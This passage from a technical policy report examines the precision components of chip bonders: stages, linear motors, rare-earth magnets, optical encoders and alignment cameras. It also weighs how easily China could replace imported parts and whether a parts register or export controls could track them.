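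A bonder can use a main stage to carry the die or wafer quickly to within about a micrometre of the target. Cameras then measure the remaining error, and a small stage on top of the main one corrects it.

The fine stage usually relies on piezoelectric ceramic, which lengthens by about a thousandth when a voltage is applied. A 20-millimetre stack therefore moves by 20 micrometres, far more than needed to correct a one-micrometre miss. Thin metal strips called flexures bend to guide the movement without friction or play. The ceramic does not return to exactly the same length at the same voltage, so the fine stage also needs its own position sensor.

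Yinguan's *Advanced Packaging Hybrid Bonding Equipment Motion System* offers Chinese toolmakers an air-bearing main stage combined with a piezoelectric stage with "nm-level positioning accuracy" and a voice-coil motor for the vertical axis. A voice-coil motor has a single coil in a magnetic field, like a loudspeaker, and suits short, gentle movements. Yinguan can cool the coil with water, or add a magnetic spring that carries part of the weight so that the motor produces less heat.

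The fine stage lets a state use a less accurate main stage, but the main stage must still be stable. The HS1000, with a stability of ±25 nanometres, would use up the whole stage allowance in the earlier budget even before the head applied any force. The L4S210-350 would leave most of the allowance free, although Yinguan's 2-nanometre figure is for a platform with active vibration isolation, and the moving parts in a bonder would cause more vibration.

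### Catalogue figures and evidence of use

The published figures do not show a clear gap between the American and the Chinese stages, except in speed.

| Stage | Longest travel | Top speed | Peak acceleration | Accuracy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerotech PlanarHD (2009) | 500 mm | 2 m/s | 5 g | ±0.3 µm | 0.05 µm |
| Yinguan AXY110 | 180 mm | 0.8 m/s | 2 g | ±0.2 µm | ±0.1 µm |
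| Yinguan L4S210-350 | 350 mm | 1 m/s | 1 g | ±1 µm | ±0.5 µm |
| Yinguan HS1000 | 550 mm | 1.2 m/s | 1.2 g | ±1 µm | ±0.4 µm |

The AXY110 looks more accurate than the American stage, but it travels about a third as far, and short stages are easier to make accurate. Its specification also appears to contain a mistake. Yinguan lists a moving mass of 10 kilograms and an acceleration of 2 g for the lower axis, which would take 196 newtons, more than twice the motor's peak force of 85 newtons. It lists 2.8 kilograms and 0.7 g for the upper axis. The two accelerations may have been switched, since exchanging them would keep both axes within the peak force.

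Speed does not reliably indicate a better supplier either. Newport's HybrYX reaches 600 millimetres per second and 0.6 g, according to Laser Focus World's *MKS Newport XY hybrid stages* (2025), so it is slower than all three Yinguan stages. Newport's *High Performance Air Bearing Stage Capabilities & Solutions* also lists a stage with 5 g of acceleration and "nanometer accuracy".

None of these numbers comes from a bonder joining dies. Aerotech's *Advanced Packaging* advertises single-digit nanometre stability and fast settling for hybrid bonding, but names no bonder that uses Aerotech's stages. Bressi, a business development manager at Aerotech, mentions production environments for hybrid bonding without identifying any. Yinguan's hybrid-bonding page names no customers and wrongly credits CXMT with a two-wafer memory design that belongs to YMTC, another Chinese company. The datasheets for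 the HS1000 and the L4S210-350 list wafer measurement, cutting and laser heating as uses, but not bonding.

The best evidence on Yinguan's production comes from its application to list on the Shanghai stock exchange. Revenue rose from 76 million yuan in 2023 to 325 million in 2025, and orders in hand stood at 629 million yuan at the end of June 2026, according to *隐冠半导体科创板IPO问询回复* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Stages in volume production supplied 69 per cent of stage revenue in 2025, up from 44 per cent in 2023. *上海隐冠科创板IPO回复首轮问询* (王, 2026) reports that the company made a profit in the first half of 2026, but that whether the profit will last remains a concern. These figures deserve more trust than a catalogue because a company that misstates its sales to a stock exchange risks punishment.

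They show that Chinese toolmakers buy Yinguan's stages in quantity, but mostly for inspection and measurement. 凤凰网 lists wafer bonding as an application without giving its share of sales. Inspection stages have to move quickly, settle and stay still, so much of the skill should carry over to bonding, but they do not have to withstand a bond head pressing on them. Chinese demand for bonding stages may also be small so far. The packaging-equipment startup that the large toolmaker Naura agreed to buy in October 2026 had not reached mass production, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026).

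European and American companies have long led the world market for precision stages, and 凤凰网 names Switzerland's ETEL as an example. A coalition of supplier countries would therefore need Switzerland as well as the United States and Germany, and also Israel, where ACS is based. The list of supplier countries is longer for linear motors alone, because Yaskawa in Japan, Tecnotion in the Netherlands, Akribis in Singapore and Hiwin in Taiwan all make them.

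### Magnets from China

The coalition would itself depend on China for the strong, compact magnets in linear motors. These magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes roughly 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets.

In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain some of them, including neodymium magnets with added dysprosium or terbium. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and several car factories abroad had to stop work. In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. Companies outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value, and officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment case by case. After talks with the United States, China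 suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, a category that includes the controlled rare earths, to military users in Japan and to anyone who helps strengthen Japan's armed forces.

Bonders need only small quantities of magnets. A metre of ironless motor track with magnets on both sides, each row 30 millimetres wide and 5 millimetres thick, holds about 300 cubic centimetres of magnet, or 2.25 kilograms. A bonder with three metres of this track would contain about 7 kilograms. Yinguan's hybrid-bonding page quotes a Besi forecast of demand for 1,400 hybrid bonders in 2030. At 7 kilograms each, they would need under 10 tonnes of magnets, compared with the more than 50,000 tonnes China exports in a normal year.

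Stage makers could stockpile that much or buy it from the magnet makers in Japan and Germany, although those companies have relied on China for much of their raw material. Stage makers could also avoid some of the controls by using magnets without dysprosium or terbium. These elements mainly help magnets withstand heat, and a well-cooled linear motor may not need them.

China could therefore do little to stop the production of bonder motors, but it could respond to restrictions on them by withholding magnets from car makers and other large industries. Coalition governments would probably weigh that risk before blocking motor sales to China. A register that recorded sales without blocking them would give China less reason to retaliate.

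The 0.1 per cent rule also shows why small parts inside large machines are hard to track. Yinguan's page puts the price of a hybrid bonder at $1.5 million to $2.5 million. Even at $200 a kilogram, 7 kilograms of magnets would cost $1,400, just under 0.1 per cent of the price of the cheapest machine. Motors shipped separately would exceed the threshold, but a finished bonder might not.

### The four tests, part by part

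Linear motors make a poor chokepoint. A fast bonder needs them, but companies in many countries sell them. Yinguan has its own production line for special motors, according to its profile on the industry association SEMI's website. Linear motors are also used in machine tools, printers and laboratory equipment. A serial number on the coil unit would not help inspectors much, because a buyer can order the coils and the magnet track separately and put them in any machine of the right size.

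Air bearings matter more for hybrid bonding than for thermocompression, where good mechanical guides may be enough. Making the bearing surfaces flat takes skill and patient measurement, but Yinguan already sells air-bearing stages. Few specialised parts cross a border if the stage maker grinds its own guides. Inspectors would have more success with a compact finished product such as the one in AZoNano's *A-110 Compact Air Bearing Linear Stage for High-Precision Motion* (2026), which combines the bearing, motor and encoder in one unit.

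Fine stages are somewhat better candidates for tracking. A hybrid bonder needs either a fine stage or an exceptionally good main stage, and fewer companies make piezoelectric positioners than make motors. Manufacturers usually calibrate each unit individually, so it already has a serial number and a test record. Yinguan's piezoelectric line weakens the case for tracking, though it is unclear whether its products would survive millions of bonding cycles. Thermocompression at 2 micrometres can do without a fine stage.

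Motion controllers are the easiest to trace, because a maker could store an identity in the electronics and require the owner to renew a software licence. They may also take the longest to replace well. Bressi describes toolmakers that switch control systems between prototype and volume production, then have to retune and retest the machine and reconnect its software, which often delays the launch. A state that lost its imported controllers would have to do the same work, but it would mainly need engineering time. Yinguan makes drive controls too, and a state could accept slower settling while its engineers improved the software.

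Bressi also argues that nanometre-scale precision comes from the whole motion system rather than any one component. Aerotech has an interest in that view because it sells whole systems, but the error budget supports the claim. If Bressi is right, a state with good engineers could build an accurate stage from ordinary parts, and buying every part on a list would not guarantee success.

Complete stages are easier to track than their parts. The HS1000 is about a metre square and weighs 666 kilograms, and few buyers need one. A register could record every such stage that is imported, but it would not cover one that a Chinese bonder maker bought from Yinguan. Yinguan was founded in 2019, and by 2023 volume products brought in 44 per cent of its stage revenue. If that pace is typical, a state that starts with experienced engineers might replace imported inspection stages in about four years, and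 in China those years have already passed.

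## Optical encoders and alignment cameras

A motor can correct only errors that the machine has measured. A photograph may show that the die has to move 800 nanometres to the left, but the controller relies on the encoder to measure how far the die has moved.

### How an encoder reads a grating

An optical encoder has two parts that never touch, a scale and a scanning head. The scale is a strip of glass or steel with a grating of fine, evenly spaced parallel lines. The scanning head moves along the scale and shines light on it through a second, smaller grating. As the head moves, the lines of the two gratings alternately line up and block each other's gaps, so the light reaching the detectors rises and falls in a smooth wave. The distance over which the wave repeats is the signal period, and counting the waves gives a rough position.

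The method suits gratings with lines at least 10 micrometres apart, according to *Exposed Linear Encoders* (2021), a catalogue from HEIDENHAIN, the German company that leads the market. Finer lines diffract light too strongly to cast clean shadows, so HEIDENHAIN's finer encoders use the diffraction instead. The scale splits the light into two beams, and movement shifts their waves in opposite directions. When the beams recombine, the light brightens and fades twice for each line, so the signal period is half the line spacing. Beams diffracted at steeper angles can shorten the period further. *High-order diffraction gratings with an isosceles triangle profile*, by Ren, Li and colleagues, reports eight periods from lines 4.82 micrometres apart, or one every 0.6 micrometres.

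The head produces two waves, a quarter of a period apart. At any moment their values match the sine and cosine of a single angle, which gives the position within the period:

position = signal period × angle ÷ 360°

With a period of 4 micrometres and readings of 0.50 and 0.87, the angle is 30 degrees and the head is 333 nanometres past the start of the period. If the electronics divide the full circle into 4,000 parts, a process called interpolation, the encoder counts in steps of one nanometre. Renishaw, a British company and HEIDENHAIN's best-known competitor, recommends interpolation as a cheaper way to get nanometre steps than using a finer grating.

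The steps are even only if the waves are regular. Two perfect waves plotted against each other trace a circle centred on zero. If the centre is off by 1 per cent of the radius, the position is wrong by up to 6 nanometres with a 4-micrometre period and up to 32 nanometres with a 20-micrometre period. A finer scale therefore gives smaller interpolation errors, but a coarser one is easier to install and allows higher speeds, according to Renishaw's *Optical encoders frequently asked questions*.

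### Why resolution differs from accuracy

HEIDENHAIN's catalogue lists the interpolation error separately from the accuracy grade, which limits the error of the scale itself over any stretch of up to a metre.

| HEIDENHAIN series | Signal period | Interpolation error | Best accuracy grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIP 300 | 0.128 µm | ±0.01 nm | ±0.5 µm |
| LIP 200 | 0.512 µm | ±0.4 nm | ±1 µm |
| LIP 6000 | 4 µm | ±4 nm | ±1 µm |
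| LIDA 400 | 20 µm | ±45 nm | ±1 µm |
| LIDA 200 | 200 µm | ±2,000 nm | ±15 µm |

The LIP 200 interpolates about a hundred times better than the LIDA 400, but its best accuracy grade is the same. Interpolation only divides the space between two lines on the scale, so it can't correct errors that arise when the lines are slightly out of place or the scale has stretched.

Beijing U-Precision Tech, a Chinese maker of stages and chipmaking tools, uses Renishaw's TONiC encoders in its stages. The encoders can count in steps of 1 nanometre, but the stages position a load only to within 0.5 micrometres, according to Renishaw's *TONiC™ encoders are key for advanced precision measurement and control*.

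A bonder can tolerate a good deal of error in its encoder scale. If its camera photographs the marks where the die will land, the last correction may be a micrometre or less, and interpolation error matters most. If the bonder photographs the die in one place and bonds it 300 millimetres away, the scale can add an error of several hundred nanometres. That error is nearly the same every time, so the toolmaker can bond a few test dies, measure their offset and subtract it. Errors that change from hour to hour are much harder to remove.

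### Errors from heat and tilt

When a scale warms up, its lines move apart, and the head cannot detect the change. Steel typically grows by about 11 parts per million for each degree. For a steel scale 300 millimetres long that warms by a hundredth of a degree:

300 mm × 0.000011 × 0.01 = 0.000033 mm = 33 nm

This slightly exceeds the 30 nanometres that the earlier error budget allows for all heat expansion. A person standing beside an open machine could warm it by more than a hundredth of a degree.

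HEIDENHAIN makes the scales of its finest encoders from Zerodur, a glass ceramic that expands less than a hundredth as much as steel. The same warming would lengthen a Zerodur scale by about 0.3 nanometres at most. However, the rest of the machine still expands, so the scale gives a correct position on a frame that has changed shape. HEIDENHAIN generally advises choosing a scale that expands like the workpiece. U-Precision mostly uses a steel tape 0.1 millimetres thick, fixed to a granite base so that it stretches and shrinks with the granite. Granite is heavy and warms slowly, so a brief change in air temperature has little effect.

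Tilt causes an error because the encoder and the die are in different places. Suppose the scale is 50 millimetres below the die, and the carriage tilts by one microradian, the angle of a metre-long beam with one end raised by a micrometre:

50 mm × 0.000001 = 0.00005 mm = 50 nm

The die moves 50 nanometres, half of Besi's 100-nanometre allowance, while the encoder reading stays the same. Engineers call this an Abbé error. HEIDENHAIN recommends mounting the scale at the height of the table to reduce the offset, but in a bonder the wafer, the head and the camera also need that space.

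The machine can also measure the tilt and correct for it. If two scanning heads are mounted 100 millimetres apart vertically, a tilt of one microradian makes their readings differ by 100 nanometres. Even if each head were wrong by 4 nanometres, in opposite directions, the error at the die after correction would be 4 nanometres, compared with 50 without it.

In a press release on hybrid bonding, HEIDENHAIN (2024) promoted encoders of this kind under the name Dplus. They measure up to six directions of movement and rotation. The simplest version, with two heads, is accurate to better than a micrometre at up to 5,000 dies an hour. HEIDENHAIN says the industry currently needs accuracy of 200 nanometres, and forecasts that versions with more heads will bring errors well below that. A competitor, Renishaw (2026), announced that it would show its own multi-axis encoders to chip-equipment makers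 at a trade fair in Taiwan.

### How good the encoder has to be

The earlier budget allows 20 nanometres of error for the encoder. A LIP 6000, with an interpolation error of 4 nanometres, would use little of that. Renishaw gives an error below 30 nanometres for the TONiC. Using 30 instead of 20 raises the total from 48 to 53 nanometres, and the LIDA 400's 45 would raise it to 63. Both totals are well under the 100 nanometres Besi publishes for hybrid bonding. With the other errors unchanged, the encoder's error could reach 90 nanometres before the bonder exceeded that limit.

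These calculations somewhat understate the problems with the worse encoders, because an interpolation error also makes the controller react to movements that have not happened, which disturbs the speed of the axis and can make the stage less steady. Still, a hybrid bonder does not seem to need the best encoder available, and a thermocompression bonder with an accuracy of 2 micrometres could use any of the encoders in the table except the LIDA 200.

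### Who makes encoders of this grade

According to HEIDENHAIN's *Higher accuracy and productivity for advanced packaging*, the company sells encoders for both thermocompression and hybrid bonding, along with motion systems from ETEL, a Swiss stage maker in the same group. Renishaw offers its VIONiC encoder, which measures in steps as small as 2.5 nanometres, for die placement and wire bonding, according to its *Precision stages*.

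Several Japanese companies make encoders. Mitutoyo sells linear encoders, and Magnescale makes laser-read scales for chipmaking tools. Nikon has shipped more than 12 million absolute encoders, according to its *Absolute Encoders*, but they are mainly for measuring rotation in servo motors. Fagor in Spain and Celera Motion in the United States also make linear encoders.

HEIDENHAIN has more than half of the world market for optical linear encoders, according to QYResearch's *Global Optical Linear Encoders Sales Market Report, Competitive Analysis and Regional Opportunities* (2026). QYResearch puts that market at $464 million in 2025, while 360iResearch's *Optical Linear Encoders Market* puts it at $1.35 billion. The two companies must be counting different things, so HEIDENHAIN's market share is uncertain too. That share also covers encoders of every grade, and the largest group of buyers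 makes machine tools, so HEIDENHAIN's share of the encoders used in bonders could be higher or lower.

The finest encoders probably come mainly from Germany, Britain and Japan. That is a shorter list than for linear motors, but all three countries would have to take part. If one stayed out, a bonder maker could switch to that country's encoders after redesigning the mounts and some of the electronics.

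### Chinese encoders

Chinese toolmakers have had good reasons to buy abroad. U-Precision chose Renishaw after what U-Precision's president, Sun Guohua, called an exhaustive evaluation, and its wafer-bonding machines use Renishaw encoders too. Unlike die bonders, these machines join whole wafers, but they also have to align two surfaces precisely. Renishaw's *現代精密測控的關鍵* (2020), the Chinese version of the case study, described U-Precision as the only company in China then developing such machines. The account is good evidence of what U-Precision bought, but because it is more than six years old and comes from the supplier, it is weak evidence that U-Precision had no alternative.

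The Tsinghua University survey of absolute linear encoders, *A Review* (2025), concludes that China's best encoders still lag in accuracy, reliability and the move to industrial production, and that China mainly imports the core technology of high-end sensors. *Grating Interference Ultra-Precision Measurement Technology Applied to High-End Equipment* (Liu, Lu and Jiang, 2026) also compares Chinese and foreign research and identifies critical gaps. Researchers who want funding to close a gap have some reason to emphasise it, but U-Precision's purchases also suggest that Chinese encoders lag.

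Laboratory results look considerably better. *Research on Reflective Two-Dimensional Grating Measurement System* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder built at Xi'an Jiaotong University that measures in two directions at once over an area 500 millimetres square. It reports an accuracy of ±0.3 micrometres and a resolution of 5 nanometres. HEIDENHAIN's catalogue has a two-direction encoder with an accuracy of ±2 micrometres over a standard area only 68 millimetres square.

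The comparison favours the Xi'an encoder, because HEIDENHAIN guarantees its figure for every unit it sells, while a laboratory can report the figure for its best unit. Individual HEIDENHAIN scales can be much more accurate than guaranteed. The catalogue reproduces a 2014 certificate for a LIP 201 scale guaranteed to ±1 micrometre, whose measured errors stayed within ±0.3 micrometres over 670 millimetres. The measuring machine's uncertainty over that distance was about 0.3 micrometres.

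Ren and colleagues, at the same university, measured an accuracy of 37 nanometres and a repeatability of 3.7 nanometres, but over only 1 millimetre of travel. That would be enough for a fine stage, which moves by micrometres, but the result is little evidence of performance on a main stage.

*Development of Miniature Optical Encoder for Precise Displacement Measurement* (Wei, Zhang and Wu, 2021) describes a small prototype built at Tsinghua with a repeatability of ±30 nanometres. Its reading drifted by 70 nanometres over six hours but only 5 nanometres over ten seconds, which is good. The ten-second drift matters more because a bonder takes new photographs for each die. Speed is a bigger problem. The prototype was designed for 10 millimetres per second, so a 300-millimetre move would take half a minute. The TONiC can run at 3.6 metres per second when it counts in 100-nanometre steps.

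Consistent production may be the hardest thing to copy. HEIDENHAIN makes its master gratings on dividing engines it built itself, then reproduces the lines by photolithography, the process chip factories use to print circuits. In a country with a chip industry, photomask makers already write patterns on glass plates about 150 millimetres across, with position errors of tens of nanometres or less, so they could also write a short master grating. The country would still have to develop the scanning head and its signal electronics.

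QYResearch lists four Chinese companies among the main makers, including Changchun Yuheng Optics. *A Review* reports that the Changchun Institute of Optics developed China's first single-track absolute encoder suitable for industrial production in 2009, and 16 years later the survey still found a gap. Those 16 years may overstate how long substitution would take without imports, because for most of that time Chinese toolmakers could order from Germany or Britain, so few of them had a reason to put up with a worse domestic product while its maker improved it.

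### Finding marks on two facing surfaces

Aligning parts with a camera is harder than measuring position with an encoder, because the two surfaces to be compared face each other. Toolmakers can point one camera up at the die and another down at the target, but they then need to know the exact distance between the cameras, which changes with temperature. A prism in the gap can send both views to a single camera, which removes most of this error, but the machine has to move the prism out of the way before the die descends.

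ASMPT's AMICRA NANO instead has a hole through the centre of the bonding tool, which lets the camera view the die and substrate at the same time, according to messe.tv's *ASMPT AMICRA NANO*. Electronic Specifier's *Hybrid bonding for data highways* gives the machine's accuracy as 0.2 micrometres at 3 sigma. ASMPT developed it for packages that combine optical and electronic chips. Messe.tv lists a speed of 200 dies an hour, well below the usual rate for thermocompression.

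An infrared camera above the die can photograph the target through the silicon. Silicon absorbs light efficiently only if each photon has enough energy to free an electron, which requires a wavelength shorter than about 1.1 micrometres. Silicon therefore absorbs visible light, while infrared light with a wavelength above that limit mostly passes through. Metal blocks infrared light, so the chip's designers have to leave a metal-free window around each mark.

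Ordinary camera sensors are made of silicon, like the chips, and detect light by absorbing it. They therefore detect very little light at the wavelengths that pass through a chip most easily. Sensors made of indium gallium arsenide (InGaAs) detect wavelengths up to about 1.7 micrometres, but they cost far more and fewer companies make them.

A silicon sensor may be enough when the dies are thin. Ignoring reflections, a wafer of the usual thickness, 775 micrometres, transmits less than 1 per cent of light at a wavelength of 1.0 micrometre, while a memory die ground down to 50 micrometres transmits nearly three-quarters. Silicon sensors still have some sensitivity at that wavelength, so with a strong lamp one could probably photograph marks through a single HBM die. It would do much worse through a whole stack.

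### Measuring finer than the lens can resolve

A lens blurs every point into a small disc. The closest two points that it can separate are roughly:

0.61 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. At a wavelength of 1.1 micrometres and a numerical aperture of 0.5, the resolution limit is 1.3 micrometres, thirteen times Besi's total error allowance. Green light would halve this limit but would not pass through the silicon.

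The bonder can still align much more finely because it only has to find the centre of a mark of known shape, not separate two points. The blur spreads the mark's left and right edges equally, so the midpoint doesn't move. The software also averages many measurements. If it can find an edge in one row of pixels to within 50 nanometres, and the errors are random, averaging 100 rows reduces the uncertainty to 5 nanometres.

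Averaging does not reduce errors that affect every row alike, such as those caused by uneven polishing of a mark or by lens distortion at the edge of the picture. The die will also land 50 nanometres off if its mark is 50 micrometres above the mark on the target and the camera's line of sight is one milliradian away from the direction in which the head descends. If an error of this kind is constant, the toolmaker can measure it with test dies and subtract it, as with the scale. Alignment accuracy therefore depends heavily on the stability of the camera mount and on the toolmaker's calibration of the finished machine, and the camera supplier does not provide either.

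### Where the camera's parts come from

Bonder makers rarely name their camera suppliers publicly. The companies below sell the right general kind of part, but may not supply bonder makers.

| Part | Suppliers outside China | Suppliers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon sensor | Sony (Japan), onsemi (United States) | Gpixel, SmartSens |
| InGaAs sensor | Sony, Hamamatsu (Japan) | GHOPTO |
| Microscope lens | Mitutoyo, Nikon (Japan), Zeiss (Germany) | Ningbo Yongxin Optics |
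| Light source | CCS (Japan) | OPT Machine Vision |
| Image software | Cognex (United States), MVTec (Germany) | Hikrobot |

Light sources are the easiest part to replace, since infrared LEDs are cheap. Silicon sensors are nearly as easy to replace, because factories worldwide use them in inspection cameras. InGaAs sensors are the scarcest. They also have military uses, which is why governments already restrict some infrared cameras.

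Lenses fall somewhere in between. Mitutoyo sells a near-infrared microscope lens with a numerical aperture of 0.5 as a standard product, so a bonder maker does not need a custom design. Making a lens of the same quality in China may take some effort, but calibration can remove small distortions.

Listing software in a register of parts would not be useful, because a state can copy it without moving anything across a border, and methods for fitting the centre of an alignment mark have been in textbooks for decades. The calibration routines for a particular bonder are more valuable, but the bonder maker normally writes those itself.

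### Serial numbers and ordinary buyers

Encoders are easier to trace than heaters or motors. HEIDENHAIN tests every linear encoder before shipping it, and for the LIP series and the two-direction encoders it adds a chart of the measured errors. A 2014 certificate shows the serial number of the scale next to its error curve. A register could require the maker to report that number and the buyer's name, using records the maker already creates.

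Some encoders also have an electronic ID. HEIDENHAIN's EnDat 3 interface sends the controller what the company calls an electronic ID label, intended for automatic setup. Inspectors could read these labels through a bonder's controller, without opening the machine, and compare them with the encoder maker's sales records. But a label designed for setup may be easy to forge, and many encoders send the controller only the two analogue waves, which contain no ID.

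Encoders are also hard to track because the scale and the head that reads it are separate parts, so a serial number on one does not identify the other. Steel tape scales are especially difficult because some users buy the tape by the reel and cut it to length. The best candidates for tracking are complete units such as HEIDENHAIN's calibrated Dplus assemblies, which combine scales with several heads and have far fewer ordinary uses.

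Single encoders have many uses outside chip bonding. HEIDENHAIN's catalogue lists circuit-board assembly machines, diamond lathes, grinding machines and measuring microscopes. In China, Haozhi fits Renishaw encoders to its linear motors and rotary tables, according to Renishaw's *雷尼绍光栅全面提升直驱电机的整体性能*. The trade site jgvogel.cn reported in June 2026 that Weier uses three series of Renishaw encoders in its measuring instruments. If each of the 1,400 hybrid bonders in Besi's forecast for 2030 used ten encoders at an assumed $2,000 each, the encoders would cost $28 million, or 6 per cent of QYResearch's figure for the 2025 encoder market. Inspectors would have to find that small share among sales to machine shops, a trade through which European encoders have reached Russia despite sanctions.

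A state could also take encoders out of machines it already owns. A three-axis measuring machine contains at least three good ones. Encoders last a long time because nothing in them rubs together except the bearings and seals of some enclosed types, and HEIDENHAIN designs its encoders for 20 years of service unless it specifies otherwise. A stock bought before an agreement would therefore remain usable for most of the agreement's life, and inspectors would have little trade in spares to monitor.

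Encoders come closest to passing the four tests in a hybrid bonder with a total error near 50 nanometres. The machine cannot work without a good encoder, only a few countries make them, and the better units have individual records. A Chinese maker starting from the university prototypes might need roughly three to five years to reach reliable production, though photomask equipment and urgent demand could shorten that. The case is much weaker at 100 nanometres, because an encoder of the LIDA 400's grade would be good enough and Chinese companies may already be able to make one. For thermocompression bonders, the substitution time is probably close to zero.

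Cameras are poor parts to track in either kind of bonder. Both need a camera, but most of the parts are ordinary and a state can choose between several optical arrangements. InGaAs sensors are a partial exception, since they usually have serial numbers and few companies make them. Tracking them would help mainly where the bonder has to photograph marks through thick silicon. A maker of HBM stacks can avoid this by aligning each thin die before placing it.

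## Chinese-assembled bonders and where their parts come from

Chinese companies sell some version of nearly every part in a bonder, but it is much harder to find out which parts Chinese bonder makers buy. The clearest case of an imported part is the Renishaw optical encoder, which U-Precision fitted in its wafer bonders. PrecisioNext says the motion platform in its Loong bonder is its own work. Reports on Naura's and Piotech's machines cover their customers and uses, but not their parts.

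| Machine | What it joins | Claimed accuracy | Stage reached | Parts the maker calls its own | Confirmed imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrecisioNext Loong | Dies, by thermocompression | ±1 µm | Test samples, August 2025 | Motion platform | – |
| PrecisioNext Loong Advance | Dies, by thermocompression | ±0.5 µm | Launched October 2025 | – | – |
| Naura Qomola HPD30 | Dies to wafers, by hybrid bonding | – | Customer verification, reported March 2026 | – | – |
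| U-Precision wafer bonders | Whole wafers | 200 nm (reported) | Developed, sales unclear | Motion stages | Optical encoders |
| Piotech Dione 300 | Whole wafers | – | Volume use, repeat orders | – | – |

A dash marks a detail missing from the company statements, news stories and broker's report on that machine. The company may have given it elsewhere.

### PrecisioNext's Loong

PrecisioNext, based in Dongguan, China, announced in August 2025 that its Loong thermocompression bonder had completed test samples of CoWoS-L packaging for Chinese AI chips. CoWoS is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's method of mounting processors and HBM stacks on a shared base. In the L version, small silicon bridges in the base carry the densest wiring. In a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (2025), PrecisioNext called this the first such test on a Chinese thermocompression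 bonder.

The test covered mounting dies on the base, which is a different job from stacking thin memory dies on each other. PrecisioNext also advertises the Loong for the whole HBM stacking process, but the release does not mention a test of that process.

PrecisioNext gives the Loong's accuracy as ±1 micrometre without a sigma level. If the figure is 3-sigma, the Loong is twice as accurate as the thermocompression machine in Besi's older brochure. If it is one standard deviation, about a third of the dies would land more than a micrometre off, and the 3-sigma figure would be 3 micrometres, worse than Besi's.

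The heating figures are more specific. PrecisioNext claims that the Loong heats at 150 °C per second and cools at 50 °C per second. To go from 160 to 280 °C, hold for one second and return, it would need:

120 ÷ 150 + 1 + 120 ÷ 50 = 4.2 seconds

Kulicke & Soffa's 2014 head did this in about 2.5 seconds. PrecisioNext also claims 25 per cent higher throughput than its international competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the slower cycle unless the Loong has more heads or saves time elsewhere.

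The Loong accepts chips up to 130 millimetres square. An aluminium nitride heater of that size, 3 millimetres thick, would need nearly 19 kilowatts to warm at 150 °C per second, calculated the same way as the 710 watts for Toray's 22-millimetre heater. The Loong's top heating rate therefore probably applies to a smaller head. Watlow advertises the same rate for its catalogue heaters, so a bonder maker could reach it without developing its own. PrecisioNext does not say who makes the Loong's heater.

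The motion platform is the only part that PrecisioNext explicitly calls self-developed. A company can design a platform and write its control software but still buy the motors, bearings and encoders. U-Precision designs its own stages but buys at least the encoders. The press release does not give the origin of the Loong's encoders, motors or cameras.

PrecisioNext could probably reach ±1 micrometre without imported parts. The four errors in the earlier budget combine to 48 nanometres, so all four could be about twenty times larger before the total reached a micrometre. That would allow an encoder error of 400 nanometres, about nine times the interpolation error of HEIDENHAIN's LIDA 400. PrecisioNext might still buy a foreign encoder because it is more dependable or the company's engineers already know it, so finding one inside a Loong would be weak evidence that the machine needed it.

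In the same release, PrecisioNext gave a target accuracy of ±0.3 micrometres for a machine that works without flux, the chemical that normally cleans oxide off the metal before soldering. Two months later it launched the Loong Advance, which uses formic acid instead of flux and has an accuracy of up to ±0.5 micrometres. Photonics Online's *PrecisioNext Launches New Generation Fluxless TCB Equipment* (2025), also a company release, does not explain the difference. The company may have been describing two different machines. An accuracy of ±0.5 micrometres still allows errors ten times as large as those in the budget.

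PrecisioNext reported that it had done thermocompression prototyping for more than ten customers. This was trial work, and the company did not report how many Loongs it had sold. It says it supplies another machine, the DA403 die bonder, in large quantities to the world's largest maker of optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light in data centres. If so, PrecisioNext already knows how to build precise placement machines in volume, and would mainly have to add the heated head and its controls to make thermocompression bonders.

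Other claims in the August release deserve more caution. PrecisioNext called itself China's only developer of thermocompression bonders good enough for CoWoS. Five months earlier, Huaan Securities' *先进封装产业+键合技术发展* (2025), a Chinese broker's report on bonding equipment, had listed another company, Quick Intelligent, that expected to finish a thermocompression prototype for advanced packaging by mid-2025. PrecisioNext also forecast that it could dominate the Chinese market by 2026, but it was looking for customers at the time.

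### Naura's Qomola HPD30

Naura, one of China's largest chip-tool makers, showed its Qomola HPD30 at a trade fair in Shanghai in March 2026. The machine bonds individual dies to a wafer by hybrid bonding. Naura was among the first companies in China to complete process verification of such a machine with a customer, according to TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026), which relies on the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily.

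Process verification normally means that the customer has run the machine on its own products and checked the results. It is stronger evidence than a sample made by the toolmaker, but it does not show that the customer has ordered more machines or started volume production. TrendForce does not name a customer or give accuracy or yield figures.

It is difficult to judge how good the HPD30's parts have to be without an accuracy figure. Huaan Securities reports that Besi shipped its first hybrid bonders with 100-nanometre accuracy in 2024 and planned to reach 50 nanometres by the end of 2025. Based on the earlier error budget, Naura could have matched Besi's 2024 machine with fairly ordinary encoders, but would need much better parts throughout to match the later target.

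Naura mainly makes tools that etch wafers or coat them with thin films. Those tools depend heavily on vacuum pumps, gas controls and radio-frequency power supplies, so Naura's experience with those parts would help it less with a bonder's stages and cameras. Naura probably buys at least some of its bonder parts. Yinguan offers Chinese toolmakers complete motion systems for hybrid bonding, but there is no public sign that the HPD30 contains one. Naura's agreement in October 2026 to buy a packaging-equipment startup suggests that it wanted more bonding products or skill than it had developed itself.

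Foreign toolmakers were still competing for these customers. At the same fair, the South Korean company Hanmi showed a thermocompression bonder for CoWoS-type packaging for the first time. As long as Chinese packaging companies can choose an imported bonder, they have less reason to help a domestic maker fix the early faults in its machine.

### U-Precision's encoders

U-Precision began with motion stages, which brought in about two-thirds of its revenue when Renishaw published its Chinese case study in 2020. The stages have up to seven axes and use linear motors. U-Precision also sold complete machines, including wafer bonders and laser annealers, which heat a wafer's surface with a laser. Renishaw says all of these products use its encoders.

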